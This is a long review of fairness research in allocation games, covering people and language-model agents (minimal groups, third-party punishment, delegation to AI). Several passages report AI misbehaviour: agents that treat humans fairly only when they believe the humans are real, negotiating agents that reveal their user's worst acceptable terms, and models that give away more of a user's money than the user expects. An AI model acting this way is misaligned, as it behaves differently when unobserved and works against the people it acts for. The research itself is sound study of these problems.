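The models in both of these studies date from 2024. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra, but put them in the recipient's position. Each model played one of four pirates sharing ten pieces of treasure, and judged whether its share was acceptable or whether to swap with another pirate. The results therefore don't show how the models would divide the treasure themselves.

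In one example, one of four pirates receives a trophy and a jacket worth $73 to them, out of treasure worth $236. This share is proportional, meaning that it is worth at least an equal part of the total, which is $59 here. The pirate may still envy another pirate whose share they value more.

Han and colleagues gave each model the questions that 150 people had answered. Models and people ranked the standards of fairness in roughly the same order, with envy-free divisions at the top, but most of the models were much stricter. When they could see everyone's treasure, people accepted 86% of shares that met proportionality or one of two weaker standards, while GPT-5.6-Terra accepted 19%. GPT-5.6-Terra gave the same answer as the matching human participant 61% of the time, compared with 67% for Phi-4, a far smaller and older model.

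When a swap would benefit both pirates, every model made it more than 80% of the time, while people did so less than half the time. A good number of people also made swaps that helped another pirate but left themselves worse off, which most of the models never did.

Envy-free divisions often don't exist, so a model that is strict about fairness could turn down a share that the person it negotiates for would gladly have taken. Han and colleagues leave to later research the question of whether models are just as strict when they act as neutral observers.

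### An allocator trained on people's votes

In all of these studies, the researchers chose the standards of fairness. Before language models were in wide use, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) at the AI company DeepMind let the recipients decide instead. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, they trained an AI system to divide money in whatever way would win the most votes. The system was a small neural network that did only this task, not a language model.

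Four people played an investment game for real money. One received 10 coins each round, and the other three received equal amounts, from 2 to 10 coins each. All four chose how many coins to put into a common fund, which grew by 60%, and an allocator then divided the fund among them.

Suppose the rich player invests 5 of 10 coins, and three poor players invest both of their 2 coins. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, and three traditional principles divide it as follows:

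| Principle | Rich player gets | Each poor player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins invested | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's own coins invested | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The last principle resembles Konow's accountability principle, because it rewards what players choose to do and ignores how much they started with. Its weakness is that the rich player gets back less than they put in. In an early experiment, poor players raised their investments under this principle but rich players didn't, so there was less money for everyone.

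Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate how people had played and voted, then trained the allocator on millions of these networks' decisions. Finally, they had new human players vote between it and other allocators. It won 66% of the votes against equal shares, 61% against payment by coins invested and 54.5% against payment by fraction invested. When the players' starting amounts were most unequal, it won 47% against payment by fraction invested, which was not reliably different from a tie.

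The allocator had learned to pay players roughly according to the fraction of their coins they invested, but it gave almost nothing to those who invested less than about half. Koster and colleagues also trained 61 people for about an hour to do the allocator's job and paid them £2 per vote. The AI system beat them with 62% of the votes, partly because the human allocators rewarded poor players too little for investing most of what they had.

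Popularity is only a rough guide to fairness, however. The best predictor of how people voted was how much they had received relative to their starting amount, so many may have voted for whatever paid them best. With three poor players for every rich one, an allocator can win by favouring the majority. But a version trained on purely self-interested simulated players favoured the poor too heavily. The rich players stopped investing, everyone earned less, and this version lost to the original with 43% of the votes. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger to minorities and suggest adding protections like those in law. They describe their method as a way to develop policies for elected officials to consider, not as an argument for government by AI.

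## Do allocators favour their own group?

A third-party allocator earns nothing from the division but may still care who gets the money. In dictator games, Americans give more to people who share their political party. But parties stand for things people care about, so this doesn't show whether simply belonging to the same group matters. In 1970, Henri Tajfel, a social psychologist at the University of Bristol, tried to find out how little it takes for people to favour their own group.

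### Groups that mean nothing

According to *The Minimal Group Paradigm and its maximal impact in research* (Otten, 2016), Tajfel planned to start with groups whose members had almost nothing in common and add features until people began to discriminate, but they discriminated before he had added any.

Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments* describes the first experiment, in which 64 schoolboys aged 14 and 15 estimated numbers of dots. The experimenters then put them into groups, supposedly according to their estimates but really at random. They told other boys that they belonged with people who preferred paintings by either Paul Klee or Wassily Kandinsky. Psychologists call these minimal groups because the members share little besides an arbitrary label.

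Each boy then divided money between two others, whom he knew only by code number and group. He never gave money to himself. *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (Tajfel, Billig and colleagues, 1971) reports that the boys favoured their own group when handing out both rewards and penalties. In later experiments that Otten reviews, people again favoured their own group when handing out rewards, but a group label alone had no reliable effect on how they handed out punishments.

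The boys may have favoured people who seemed similar to them, but Michael Billig and Tajfel got the same result in 1973 when they told participants that the groups were random (Tajfel and Turner, 1979, *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*). Critics also suspected a demand effect, since an experimenter who sorts people into groups and then has them divide money between the groups seems to want favouritism. Tajfel and Turner reply that very few participants guessed the hypothesis, and those few did not always conform to it. They also ask why people would take a mention of groups as a hint to compete rather than to be fair.

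The boys could have been following a convention about how teams behave without feeling anything for their own team. The 1971 paper discusses a general norm of this kind.

### More for the group, or more than the others?

The boys chose from tables of paired payments, which Tajfel designed to show what they were trying to achieve. Blank (2003), in *Identifying Dominant Allocation Strategies of Individuals in the Minimal Group Paradigm*, prints one with 13 options. Each step to the right adds one point for the insider (the member of the allocator's own group) and two for the outsider. These are the two ends and the middle:

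| | Left end | Middle | Right end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider gets | 7 | 13 | 19 |
| Outsider gets | 1 | 13 | 25 |
| Insider's lead | 6 | 0 | −6 |
| Total | 8 | 26 | 44 |

An allocator who wants the most points for their own group should choose the right end, even though the outsider gets more than the insider there. One who wants their group to beat the other by as much as possible should choose the left end, where the insider gets 12 fewer points than at the right end. One who wants equality should choose the middle.

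The right end also has the largest total, so researchers can't use this table to tell helping one's group from helping everybody. They use other tables for that. They also present this one with the rows swapped, so that the right end gives the insider 25 and the outsider 19. Someone who wants the insider to be ahead then switches from the left end to the right, while someone who wants equality stays in the middle.

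Tajfel and colleagues found that the size of the combined payout had no significant effect on the boys' choices. Their own group's profit had some effect, but the clearest influence was wanting their group to get more than the other, even when this meant less money for the insider. In Otten's example, an allocator might choose 11 points for the insider and 9 for the outsider over 12 and 11.

Not everyone behaves this way. When Blank sorted 32 participants by their main strategy, about half aimed for equality and only seven tried to put their own group ahead. Another six or seven seemed to be minimising the total, a goal that is hard to understand, so some of them may have chosen carelessly. So an average bias towards insiders can come from a fairly small minority.

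### A taste for one's group, or an expected favour?

Tajfel and Turner explained this favouritism by proposing that people get part of their self-esteem from their groups, and so want their group to compare well with others. These groups could be compared only by how much money they received.

But every allocator in these experiments was also a recipient. A boy who expected his own group to favour him might have favoured them in return. Toshio Yamagishi and Toko Kiyonari tested this in 2000 with a game in which two players could cooperate. People cooperated more with insiders when both players moved at once, but not when they moved first and believed that the other player would respond to their choice. If people simply preferred their own group, they should have favoured insiders in both cases.

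*Group Identity and Social Preferences* (Chen and Li, 2009) brought minimal groups into economics. Chen and Li tested 562 people, mostly students at the University of Michigan. In the main version, participants joined groups according to their taste in paintings, then discussed two more paintings with their group online. When participants divided real money between someone in their own group and someone outside it, they gave about two-thirds to the person in their own group.

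They then played games from Charness and Rabin's experiments, in which helping often cost them money. Chen and Li estimated ρ, the weight that a player who is ahead puts on the other person's payment. It was 0.474 for insiders, 0.323 for outsiders and 0.427 in sessions with no groups. A player who is ahead, and stays ahead, will give up a dollar if the other person gains more than

(1 − ρ) ÷ ρ

dollars. That is $1.11 for an insider, $2.10 for an outsider and $1.34 when there are no groups. Dividing people into groups therefore made them a little kinder to insiders and considerably less kind to outsiders. People also minded having less than an outsider, but not having less than an insider.

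To find out what caused the favouritism, Chen and Li removed the stages in which group members could help one another, which were the online discussion and the division of money between others. Without them, 56% of people treated insiders and outsiders differently in the later games, compared with 39% in the full version. People evidently don't need to have received help from their group to favour it. But they may still expect help from it, so this doesn't settle the dispute with Yamagishi and Kiyonari.

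The effect of a group label alone also varies between games when allocators have something to lose. Gary Charness, Luca Rigotti and Aldo Rustichini found that such a label made no significant difference to cooperation in two other games. In experiments that Otten describes, each person divided play money between themselves, an insider and an outsider. They kept the largest share but gave more of the rest to the insider than to the outsider.

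### Language models with group labels

In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Yujiao Chen (2026) ran similar experiments on fifteen OpenAI models and three of Anthropic's Claude models. Chen split eight agents into two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and saw a record of what it had given and received. Each agent then made a series of separate decisions, some with this record and some without.

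The favouritism score is the points given to the insider minus those given to the outsider. To isolate the effect of the label, Chen compared scores with the group names shown and hidden, without any record of earlier rounds. The agents could keep none of the ten points in one version of the task and as many as they liked in the other. The last column shows how much the record of earlier rounds added to favouritism when the agents could keep points.

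| Model | Label alone, nothing to keep | Label alone, can keep points | Added by the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 3.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 4.36 | 5.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 7.75 |
| o3 | 4.46 | 1.27 | 7.21 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 4.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.07 |

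Twelve of the OpenAI models had a label effect of more than 3 points when they could keep nothing for themselves. Among these twelve, the median effect fell from about 6 points to about 2 when they could keep some. Chen concludes that the large effect of a bare label comes mostly from using a task in which the allocator can keep nothing. Every earlier minimal-group study of language models that Chen could find had used such a task.

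Part of the fall occurs because agents that keep points have fewer to divide between the insider and the outsider. Without a record, the agents kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points on average, depending on the model. An agent that keeps eight points and gives the other two to the insider scores only 2, although it has given the outsider nothing. In one test, GPT-4.1 mini kept about four points and had a label effect of about 2.6. This was roughly 43% of what it gave away, compared with 62% when it could keep nothing, so its bias shrank, but by much less than its score did.

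A small change in wording provides better evidence against the task in which the allocator gives up nothing. When Chen deleted the sentence telling GPT-4.1 mini that it would receive nothing either way, the share of answers that gave one agent all ten points fell from over half to a quarter, although the model still could not keep any. When a model gives up nothing and the recipients differ only in their label, it has little else to base its answer on. A strong preference in this task may therefore be weak evidence of what the model would do when other considerations matter. Even the version in which the model gives up points is a mild test, because it has no use for them.

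### Copying what the group does

When the agents could keep points, the record of earlier rounds increased favouritism in 13 of the 15 OpenAI models. The effect extended to newcomers who had a group label but had never interacted with anyone. It generally grew with the number of rounds, although in two models it peaked after two rounds. In the weaker models, it also depended on the prompt's wording. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose removed the effect from GPT-4.1 mini, while nine stronger models showed it under all four wordings that Chen tried.

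Chen replaced the real record with invented ones to find out what the agents were learning. The table shows favouritism scores when the agents could keep points and the group labels were hidden, so the agents had to recognise the recipients from the record.

| Model | Each group favours its own | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favours the other | Groups favour their own, but this insider was stingy and this outsider generous |
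|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 | −0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

All 18 models favoured the outsider after seeing their own group do so. A fixed preference for one's own group should have persisted, and Chen therefore interprets the favouritism as conformity. This also explains why GPT-6 Astra showed no bias in the first table, since it had split the points evenly from the first round and never saw any favouritism to copy. Opus 5.5 is an exception because it copied generosity towards the other group but hardly copied favouritism towards its own.

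The agents could also have been repaying favours, because insiders who favour their own group are generous to the agent too. Yamagishi and Kiyonari explain people's favouritism in a similar way. The last column suggests that this generosity matters a lot, since 11 of the 15 OpenAI models preferred a generous outsider to a stingy insider. When agents turned down a free move to a richer group, they usually explained that their own group had returned their support.

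But repayment can't fully explain the favouritism. In another test, the record showed only what the agent had given, so it had no favours to repay. Thirteen of the OpenAI models still favoured the insider by at least 4.5 points. They may have been staying consistent with their own past choices more than following the group, though Astra and Sonnet 5.5 were influenced more by what others had done.

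Chen also had two insiders mistreat an agent for five rounds, then tested several ways to repair the damage. Fifteen rounds later, GPT-5.6 Terra's favouritism towards its group was 2.3 if nothing had been done, 6.9 if the two insiders had returned the points and 9.3 if the rest of the group had publicly reprimanded them. The reprimand worked without returning any points, which supports Chen's view that agents respond to signs of what their group approves of.

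### When the outsiders are human

An early OpenAI model gave more to other AI agents than to a person, so models may treat people as outsiders. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, using 64 agents running GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024. Each agent played a school student and divided points between an insider and an outsider by choosing one of 13 columns. Column 1 was best for the insider, column 7 gave both the same, and column 13 was best for the outsider.

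In one condition, both groups consisted of AI agents. In the other, the agents were told that everyone in the other group was human. The table shows the average column the agents chose when dividing points between a member of their own group and a member of the other group.

| Column 1: insider / outsider | Column 7: each gets | Average choice, AI outsiders | Average choice, human outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
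| 12 / −21 | 0 | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| 18 / 6 | 12 | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| 19 / −14 | −2 | 2.84 | 6.95 |

The agents favoured insiders over AI outsiders in all three versions. The bias was strongest in the last row, where choosing column 1 instead of column 7 also raises the total from −4 to 5. It was weakest in the first row, where the same choice lowers the total from 0 to −9. Despite the paper's title, the bias disappeared when the agents were told that the outsiders were human and believed it.

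Wang and colleagues suggest that the model has learned a norm of treating humans fairly, which applies only when it thinks a human is present. Favouritism returned when they altered the agents' profiles or memories to suggest that the supposed humans were simulated, which supports this explanation. A model that treats people well in a test may therefore behave differently if it doubts that they are real.

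The instructions also told the agents that their own final outcome depended on what others gave them, so they may have expected insiders to return the favour. That expectation would explain why the bias disappeared with human outsiders only if the agents also expected people to treat them fairly. Because the agents could keep nothing, the experiment doesn't show whether they would give anything up to favour another AI system over a person. In Yujiao Chen's experiments, the label effect for GPT-4o mini fell from 2.72 points to 1.53 when the model could keep some of the points.

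## Will an uninvolved observer pay to punish an unfair division?

When the Cornell students gave up a dollar in the 1986 experiment, the same choice rewarded a fair classmate and punished an unfair one. *Third-party punishment and social norms* (Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher, 2004) tested punishment without the reward by letting observers pay to reduce a dictator's earnings but not to help the recipient. Most observers paid when the dictator had been stingy. Researchers still disagree about why, and some doubt that people would do this in a less artificial setting.

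### A dictator, a recipient and an observer

The main experiment, with students in Zurich, went as follows:

1. The dictator received 100 points and could give the recipient, who had none, any multiple of ten up to 50.
2. The observer received 50 points. For each of the six possible gifts, the observer decided in advance how many points to spend on reducing the dictator's earnings. Experimenters call this way of asking about every case beforehand the strategy method.
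3. Every point spent took three points from the dictator. The recipient gained nothing.
4. The experimenters applied the observer's decision for the gift the dictator had actually made, and paid everyone 0.30 Swiss francs per point.

The 66 students played once and anonymously, and the instructions used the term "deduction points" instead of "punishment". An observer who spends p points keeps 50 − p, so one who cares only about money should never punish.

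About 60% of the 22 observers punished the dictator at each gift below 50. The observers spent an average of 14 points to punish a dictator who gave nothing, and about 2.8 points less for every ten points given, so dictators who split evenly lost almost nothing. Dictators who gave nothing still ended up with more, since they lost 42 points and kept 58, while those who gave half kept about 50.

Victims punished more harshly than outsiders in another experiment, with 92 students. Each recipient could punish their own dictator in one part and the dictator of a different pair in the other. For every ten points the dictator held back from an even split, victims spent about 4.5 points on punishment and outsiders about 2.1. Each point spent took three from the dictator, who lost 13.6 points when the victim punished and 6.2 when an outsider did. Holding back points therefore left the dictator worse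 off only when the victim could punish.

Fehr and Schmidt's formula allows for some of this punishment, but for an odd reason. An observer with 50 points is behind any dictator who gives less than half. Each point spent brings the observer two points closer to the dictator and one point closer to the recipient, and the formula averages the two gaps. The value of spending a point is therefore

−1 + α + β ÷ 2

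and the observer should punish if α + β ÷ 2 is above 1. With Nunnari and Pozzi's pooled estimates, the sum is only about 0.64. More importantly, the α in this calculation measures how much observers mind being poorer than the dictator, which has nothing to do with how the dictator treated the recipient.

A third experiment suggests that envy doesn't fully explain the punishment. Two players could each keep ten points or pass them to the other, and the experimenters tripled any points passed. When both players kept their points, each had less than the observer (25 points against 40), but about a fifth of the 24 observers still paid to punish them. The punishment was light, and there was some noise (8% punished a player who had passed their points to someone who kept theirs). When only one player passed their points, 46% punished the one who didn't.

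### Fifteen populations

In *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, Henrich, McElreath and colleagues (2006) tested whether this was specific to students. They ran punishment experiments with 1,762 adults from 15 populations, including foragers in Tanzania, herders in Kenya and city workers in Ghana. The sum to divide was a day's local wage, and the observer received half that amount.

Observers here could punish only by a fixed amount. For example, if the dictator gives the recipient $10 out of $100, an observer with $50 can pay $10 to take $30 from the dictator. That leaves the dictator with $60, the recipient with $10 and the observer with $40.

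Two-thirds of observers would pay to punish a dictator who gave nothing. The share ranged from about 28% among the Tsimane of Bolivia and the Hadza of Tanzania to over 90% among the Gusii and Maragoli of Kenya. In every population, fewer people punished as gifts rose towards half. Differences in age, sex, education, income and wealth explained little of the variation between populations. Some of the tendency appears early in life. ASU News' *A universal human psychological response* (2020) describes a study of children aged 4 to 14 in six societies that found similarities in how third-party punishment develops.

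Populations that punished more also gave more in a separate dictator game. In Henrich and colleagues' most careful analysis, dictators gave about 3 percentage points more (95% range 1.3 to 5.1) in populations where observers insisted on gifts 10 points larger. This fits the theory that punishment sustains norms of sharing, but the same pattern would appear if some societies have stricter norms that lead people both to share and to punish those who don't.

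### Does the design produce the punishment?

Pedersen, Kurzban and McCullough (2013), in *Do humans really punish altruistically?*, argue that the usual design exaggerates punishment. Observers can only punish or do nothing, so every careless answer counts as punishment. The strategy method presents a series of increasingly stingy gifts, and observers may conclude that the experimenter wants their answers to vary. It also asks them to predict how they would feel, and people often overestimate how upset they would be. Observers also have an audience, because the other players see the result. Finally, people who report anger may actually be envious.

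In one experiment, each of 315 students played over a computer with two supposed people, both simulated by a program. All three players started with $5, and the dictator either took $4 from the recipient or took nothing. The student was either the recipient or a witness. Everyone then received another $5, and the student could give some of it to the former dictator, do nothing, or pay 25 cents for every dollar removed from the dictator's money. No third player would see the student's choice.

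| After the dictator took $4 | Witnesses (65) | Victims (61) |
|---|---|---|
| Paid to remove some money | 17% | 34% |
| Removed at least $4, cancelling the gain | 3% | 21% |
| Average anger, from 0 to 5 | 0.53 | 1.28 |

Witnesses of unfairness were hardly angrier than witnesses of fair treatment, whose anger averaged 0.41, but they were more envious. Pedersen and colleagues then asked other people to imagine the same game. Participants in an online sample predicted about three times as much anger as real witnesses had reported, and 16% said they would remove at least $4. Students also overestimated their anger, but only 6% said they would remove that much.

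This is good evidence that people feel less outrage on a stranger's behalf than they expect to. It is weaker evidence that third-party punishment doesn't exist, because 11 of the 65 witnesses paid to punish. The design may also have discouraged punishment, since the offence was over, everyone had fresh money and the dictator no longer had any power. Pedersen and colleagues accept that they changed too much at once to show which feature of the usual design matters.

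Jillian Jordan, Katherine McAuliffe and David Rand (2015) tested two of the features separately. Online dictators with 50 cents gave either half or nothing, and observers could spend up to 10 cents on punishment, with each cent again taking three from the dictator. The table shows how many cents observers spent, on average, to punish selfish dictators.

| | Decided after learning the dictator's choice | Decided in advance |
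|---|---|---|
| Observer started with 25 cents | 2.33 | 2.32 |
| Observer started with 50 cents | 1.63 | 1.94 |

Neither the timing nor the observer's endowment made a statistically significant difference. Observers with 25 cents felt more envious, but heavier punishment was associated with anger, not envy. The top row is slightly higher, so envy could have had a small effect, but in a second experiment observers poorer than the dictator punished slightly less than those who were not.

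These observers could still only punish or do nothing, so that objection still applies. Pedersen and colleagues mention an experiment by Johan Almenberg and others in which observers could also reward. Those observers still punished a little when the dictator had given nothing. The restricted choice probably inflates the 60% figure, but it doesn't seem to account for all of it.

### Punishing to look trustworthy

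Punishing may also benefit the punisher if other people are watching. *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) starts from the idea that some people lose less by punishing than others do. Someone who gains a lot from long-term cooperation may earn the victim's gratitude, or have allies who protect them from revenge. If such people are also more trustworthy, a stranger who sees them punish has a reason to trust them.

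In the experiment, one player could pay to punish someone who had refused to share with another person. A partner who knew what the player had done then decided how much money to send the player. The experimenters tripled this money, and the player chose how much to return.

Partners sent punishers 16 percentage points more of their money than they sent to people who hadn't punished. This trust was justified, because punishers returned 8 points more. But when players had also had a chance to share money, the share who punished fell from 41% to 30%, and punishers received only 4 points more and were no more trustworthy than others. People apparently use punishment to show good character partly because they lack a better way to show it.

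In Zurich, nobody could link the punishment to the observer, so observers could not gain a reputation by punishing. Jordan and Rand (2019), in *Signaling when no one is watching*, reply that people usually are being watched and don't check each time whether they are. They predicted that even anonymous observers would punish more if they'd had no opportunity to share, and found this in experiments with 6,076 people. Another possible explanation is that people who have just refused to share feel hypocritical about punishing selfishness, but Jordan and Rand report some evidence that this is not the only cause.

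*Altruistic punishment is connected to trait anger, not trait altruism* found that when observers could also compensate the victim, punishment was associated with a general tendency to get angry but not with altruism.

### Language models as observers

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,159 adults with 4,068 model agents over 796,100 decisions, of which people made only about 64,000. The agents came from four models (OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and o3-mini, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1), each playing 1,017 personas. Each persona copied the age, gender and psychological test scores of one human participant.

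In each trial, two players had earned 30 points together, and one of them proposed a division, from 15/15 to 20/10. The observer had 10 points and could pay a price, from 0 to 9 points, to reduce the proposer's earnings to zero without changing the recipient's share. In the main study, each person or agent faced all 60 combinations of division and price.

Even the worst offer gave the recipient a third of the money, which is more than most dictators give. Punishment was also all or nothing, so a punished proposer lost everything whether they had kept 16 points or 20.

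The observer reported an emotion after seeing the division and again after deciding. Each report consisted of two numbers from −100 to 100, one for how pleasant the emotion was and one for how intense. People clicked on a grid to answer, and the models wrote the numbers.

People punished more as the division became more unequal and less as the price rose. The models punished more often than people, and mostly treated a 16/14 division much like a 20/10 one. To compare the influence of emotion and price, Liu and colleagues trained a program to predict each group's decisions, then calculated how far each piece of information shifted its predictions. In the table, a positive number means stronger negative emotion, or a higher price, went with more punishment.

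| | Influence of stated emotion | Influence of cost |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.19 | −0.29 |
| o3-mini | 0.57 | −0.23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.56 | −0.18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.44 | −0.09 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

In three of the four models, punishment decisions tracked stated emotions much more closely than they did in people, and cost deterred all four less than it deterred people. GPT-3.5 punished more when punishment cost more, which is hard to interpret as a preference of any kind. o3-mini and R1, the two models that reason before answering, were closest to people overall.

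For people, punishing cost real money, though at 0.01 yuan per point even the highest price was only about one US cent. A model is paid nothing, and the price applies only to the character it is playing. Its answer is more like a prediction of what an observer would do, or an opinion about what they should do. People who imagined being witnesses in Pedersen and colleagues' study also predicted more anger than real witnesses felt, so people answering hypothetically might be a fairer comparison for models.

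Stated emotion is also difficult to interpret. A model that writes −70 after reading about an unequal division has given a number that fits the situation, but this doesn't show that it feels anything. The number and the punishment may both follow from a judgement that the division is unfair. When Liu and colleagues correlated emotion with punishment, they controlled for the price but not for how unequal the division was.

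Liu and colleagues' stronger evidence comes from comparing results with and without the emotion questions. People and models both punished more when asked about their emotions, and the effect was larger in GPT-3.5 and the two DeepSeek models than in people. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models use emotion to make decisions. But a model's earlier answers become part of the text it works from, so a model that has just written that it feels terrible may punish only because punishing fits that answer. The personas' scores for emotional reactivity and sensitivity to injustice were another hint that emotions should matter.

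To check whether merely answering questions made people punish more, Liu and colleagues replaced the questions with simple sums, answered on the same grid. The sums did not increase punishment. A more informative check for a model would be to have it rate how unfair the division was, without mentioning feelings. If this increased punishment as much as the original questions did, there would be little reason to attribute the increase to emotion.

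Liu and colleagues collected the models' answers in June and July 2025, and these models are now well behind the best available. Two newer studies test punishment within a group, where the punisher has a stake in what the others do. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), models played a public goods game and could pay to punish one another. They often punished the players who had contributed most, although a model with 32 billion parameters tended to punish those who had contributed least. Where punishment of high contributors was strongest, it appeared in the first round, before anyone had been punished, so it can't have been revenge for earlier punishment.

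The agents in *Internal vs. External* (2026) discussed and wrote rules for their own groups. In one game, they could pay one token to take three from another player, the same rate as in Zurich. In 30 runs, they never proposed a rule that members should pay to punish each other. They did propose penalties, but left an overseer or the simulation itself to impose them.

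## What happens when people hand the dictator's decision to an AI?

A language model that gives away half of its own endowment looks fair. If the money belongs to a user who asked the model to decide for them, the same split gives away half of the user's money, and the user may have wanted to keep more. A model that acts for someone should therefore be judged by a different standard, one that considers what that person wants.

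*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) points out that an agent dealing with outsiders can face a conflict between loyalty to its principal (the person it acts for) and helpfulness to the person it is talking to. A chatbot that talks only to its user never faces this conflict. According to *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), openness and eagerness to agree are useful in an assistant but make a negotiating agent easy to exploit.

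*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models in simulated negotiations over matters such as refunds, bills and deposits. It judged them by the duties an agent owes its principal, not by whether they reached a deal. Their success rates ranged from 6% to 75%. The share of negotiations in which a model revealed the worst terms its user would accept ranged from 2% to 80%. In a test with simple rule-based agents, one sentence revealing this limit eliminated everything the agent would have gained for the user.

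An agent playing a dictator game has nobody to bargain with, so it only has to decide how much of the user's money to give away.

### What do people think a model should give?

*Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) used Krupka and Weber's method, in which raters earn a bonus for giving the most common answer. In September 2025, 1,153 people in the United Kingdom rated how appropriate each of the eleven ways of dividing £10 in whole pounds was. Half read that a person was deciding, and the other half read that a person had delegated the decision to a language model. The table shows average ratings calculated from the study's regression, on a scale from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate).

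| Given to the recipient | A person decides | A model decides |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | −0.75 | −0.85 |
| £4 | 0.18 | −0.03 |
| £5 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| £6 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| £8 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| £10 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

Both groups rated the even split highest. But eight of the eleven divisions got lower ratings when a model made them, including every division that left the dictator with more than the recipient. The differences are modest. The largest is 0.21, just under a third of one step (0.67) on the four-point scale.

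The rating of the even split fell about as much as that of a £4 gift, so some raters may dislike leaving this decision to a model at all. If they had only expected models to give more, the even split should have kept its rating. The instructions were also unclear about whose money it was. They said that a person had delegated the task, but then described the model as receiving the £10 and keeping the rest. Anyone who pictured a machine keeping money it can't use would naturally think worse of small gifts.

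In a second experiment, 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it would be to refuse each possible offer in an ultimatum game over $10. They gave about the same ratings whether a person or a model acting for a person refused the offer. People therefore seem to accept a model enforcing fairness when it moves second, even though a refusal costs its user money.

Raters thought it no more appropriate to refuse a low offer from a model than one from a person, but more acceptable to refuse an offer of more than half if it came from a model. Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people expect models to be neither ungenerous nor too generous, because excessive generosity is unfair to the user.

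The second part of this conclusion is weaker than the first. Refusing an $8 offer is an odd way to protect the user, because it costs them the remaining $2. Raters may just have thought that refusing a generous offer from a machine is less rude than refusing one from a person. They still considered both inappropriate, with average ratings of about −0.41 for refusing $8 from a model and −0.56 for refusing it from a person. In the dictator game, where a large gift costs the user just as much, both groups gave similar ratings to gifts of £8 or more.

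### Do people know what the model will do?

Someone who delegates a decision needs some idea of what the model will choose. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, had 300 Americans make choices for real money in nine problems, four of them dictator games. The participants then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on behalf of a user. They saw the chatbot's instructions, which said the user was busy and needed an answer in a fixed format but did not say what the user wanted. Participants earned 10 cents for each prediction within 10% of GPT-4o's average choice.

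| Dictator game | People gave | People predicted | GPT-4o gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 27% | 32% | 49% |
| 300 tokens | 27% | 30% | 48% |
| 100 tokens, doubled for the recipient | 29% | 33% | 64% |
| 100 tokens, halved for the recipient | 28% | 30% | 39% |

People expected GPT-4o to be slightly more generous than they were, but it was much more generous. In the first game, the average prediction was only a fifth of the way from people's own choices to GPT-4o's. If GPT-4o had decided, the average participant would have ended up with 22 fewer tokens out of 100.

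Niszczota and Antoniou's raters also considered an even split most appropriate. GPT-4o gave roughly what people say a dictator should give, but people give less when the money is their own. A loyal agent could reasonably follow either what people say is appropriate or what they actually do, so it would help to know which standard its user has in mind.

People also assumed that the model would choose somewhat as they would. In the first game, each extra token a participant gave was associated with a prediction that GPT-4o would give 0.35 tokens more. Someone who gave 50 tokens would therefore predict about 17 tokens more than someone who gave nothing. The pattern also appeared in a 200-token game that participants had not played, so they weren't simply repeating their earlier answers. Participants who used AI often were no more accurate than the others.

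He and colleagues later asked 300 other people to predict what human participants would give. These people relied on their own choices at least as much as GPT-4o did, but their average predictions were much closer, at 24 tokens compared with an actual 20. It's reasonable to use oneself as a guide to other people when there is little else to go on, but this worked badly for GPT-4o because the model was unlike most people.

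The experiment took place in January 2025, and newer models may behave more as people expect. The researchers think people will keep projecting their own preferences onto the model even then, since this habit doesn't depend on what the model does.

They also show how these errors can lead people to delegate too much. In their theory, the loss from a decision is the square of its distance from the user's ideal choice. If a model's choices are off by b and the user notices only a share r of this, then

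expected loss = (r × b)², while actual loss = b²

Suppose r is 0.2, close to the estimate for the first game. The user can also make a rough choice without studying the problem, for an average loss of 1. Studying it would take too much effort. If b is 5.1, the user expects a loss of 1.04 from delegating and so makes the rough choice. If an improved model lowers b to 4.9, the expected loss falls to 0.96. The user now delegates and actually loses 24, far more than the average loss from the rough choice.

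### Does delegating change how much people give?

People may also hand over a decision to avoid feeling responsible for it. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman let dictators with $10 involve ChatGPT, which carried out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. Involving ChatGPT made the experiment much longer, but about 35% of the dictators chose to do so, and they gave significantly less than the others. Tontrup and Sprigman conclude that sharing responsibility with an AI system makes a selfish choice easier.

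The dictators chose whether to involve ChatGPT, so the two groups may have differed from the start. But people with more generous inclinations were more likely to involve it, which on its own should have made that group's gifts larger.
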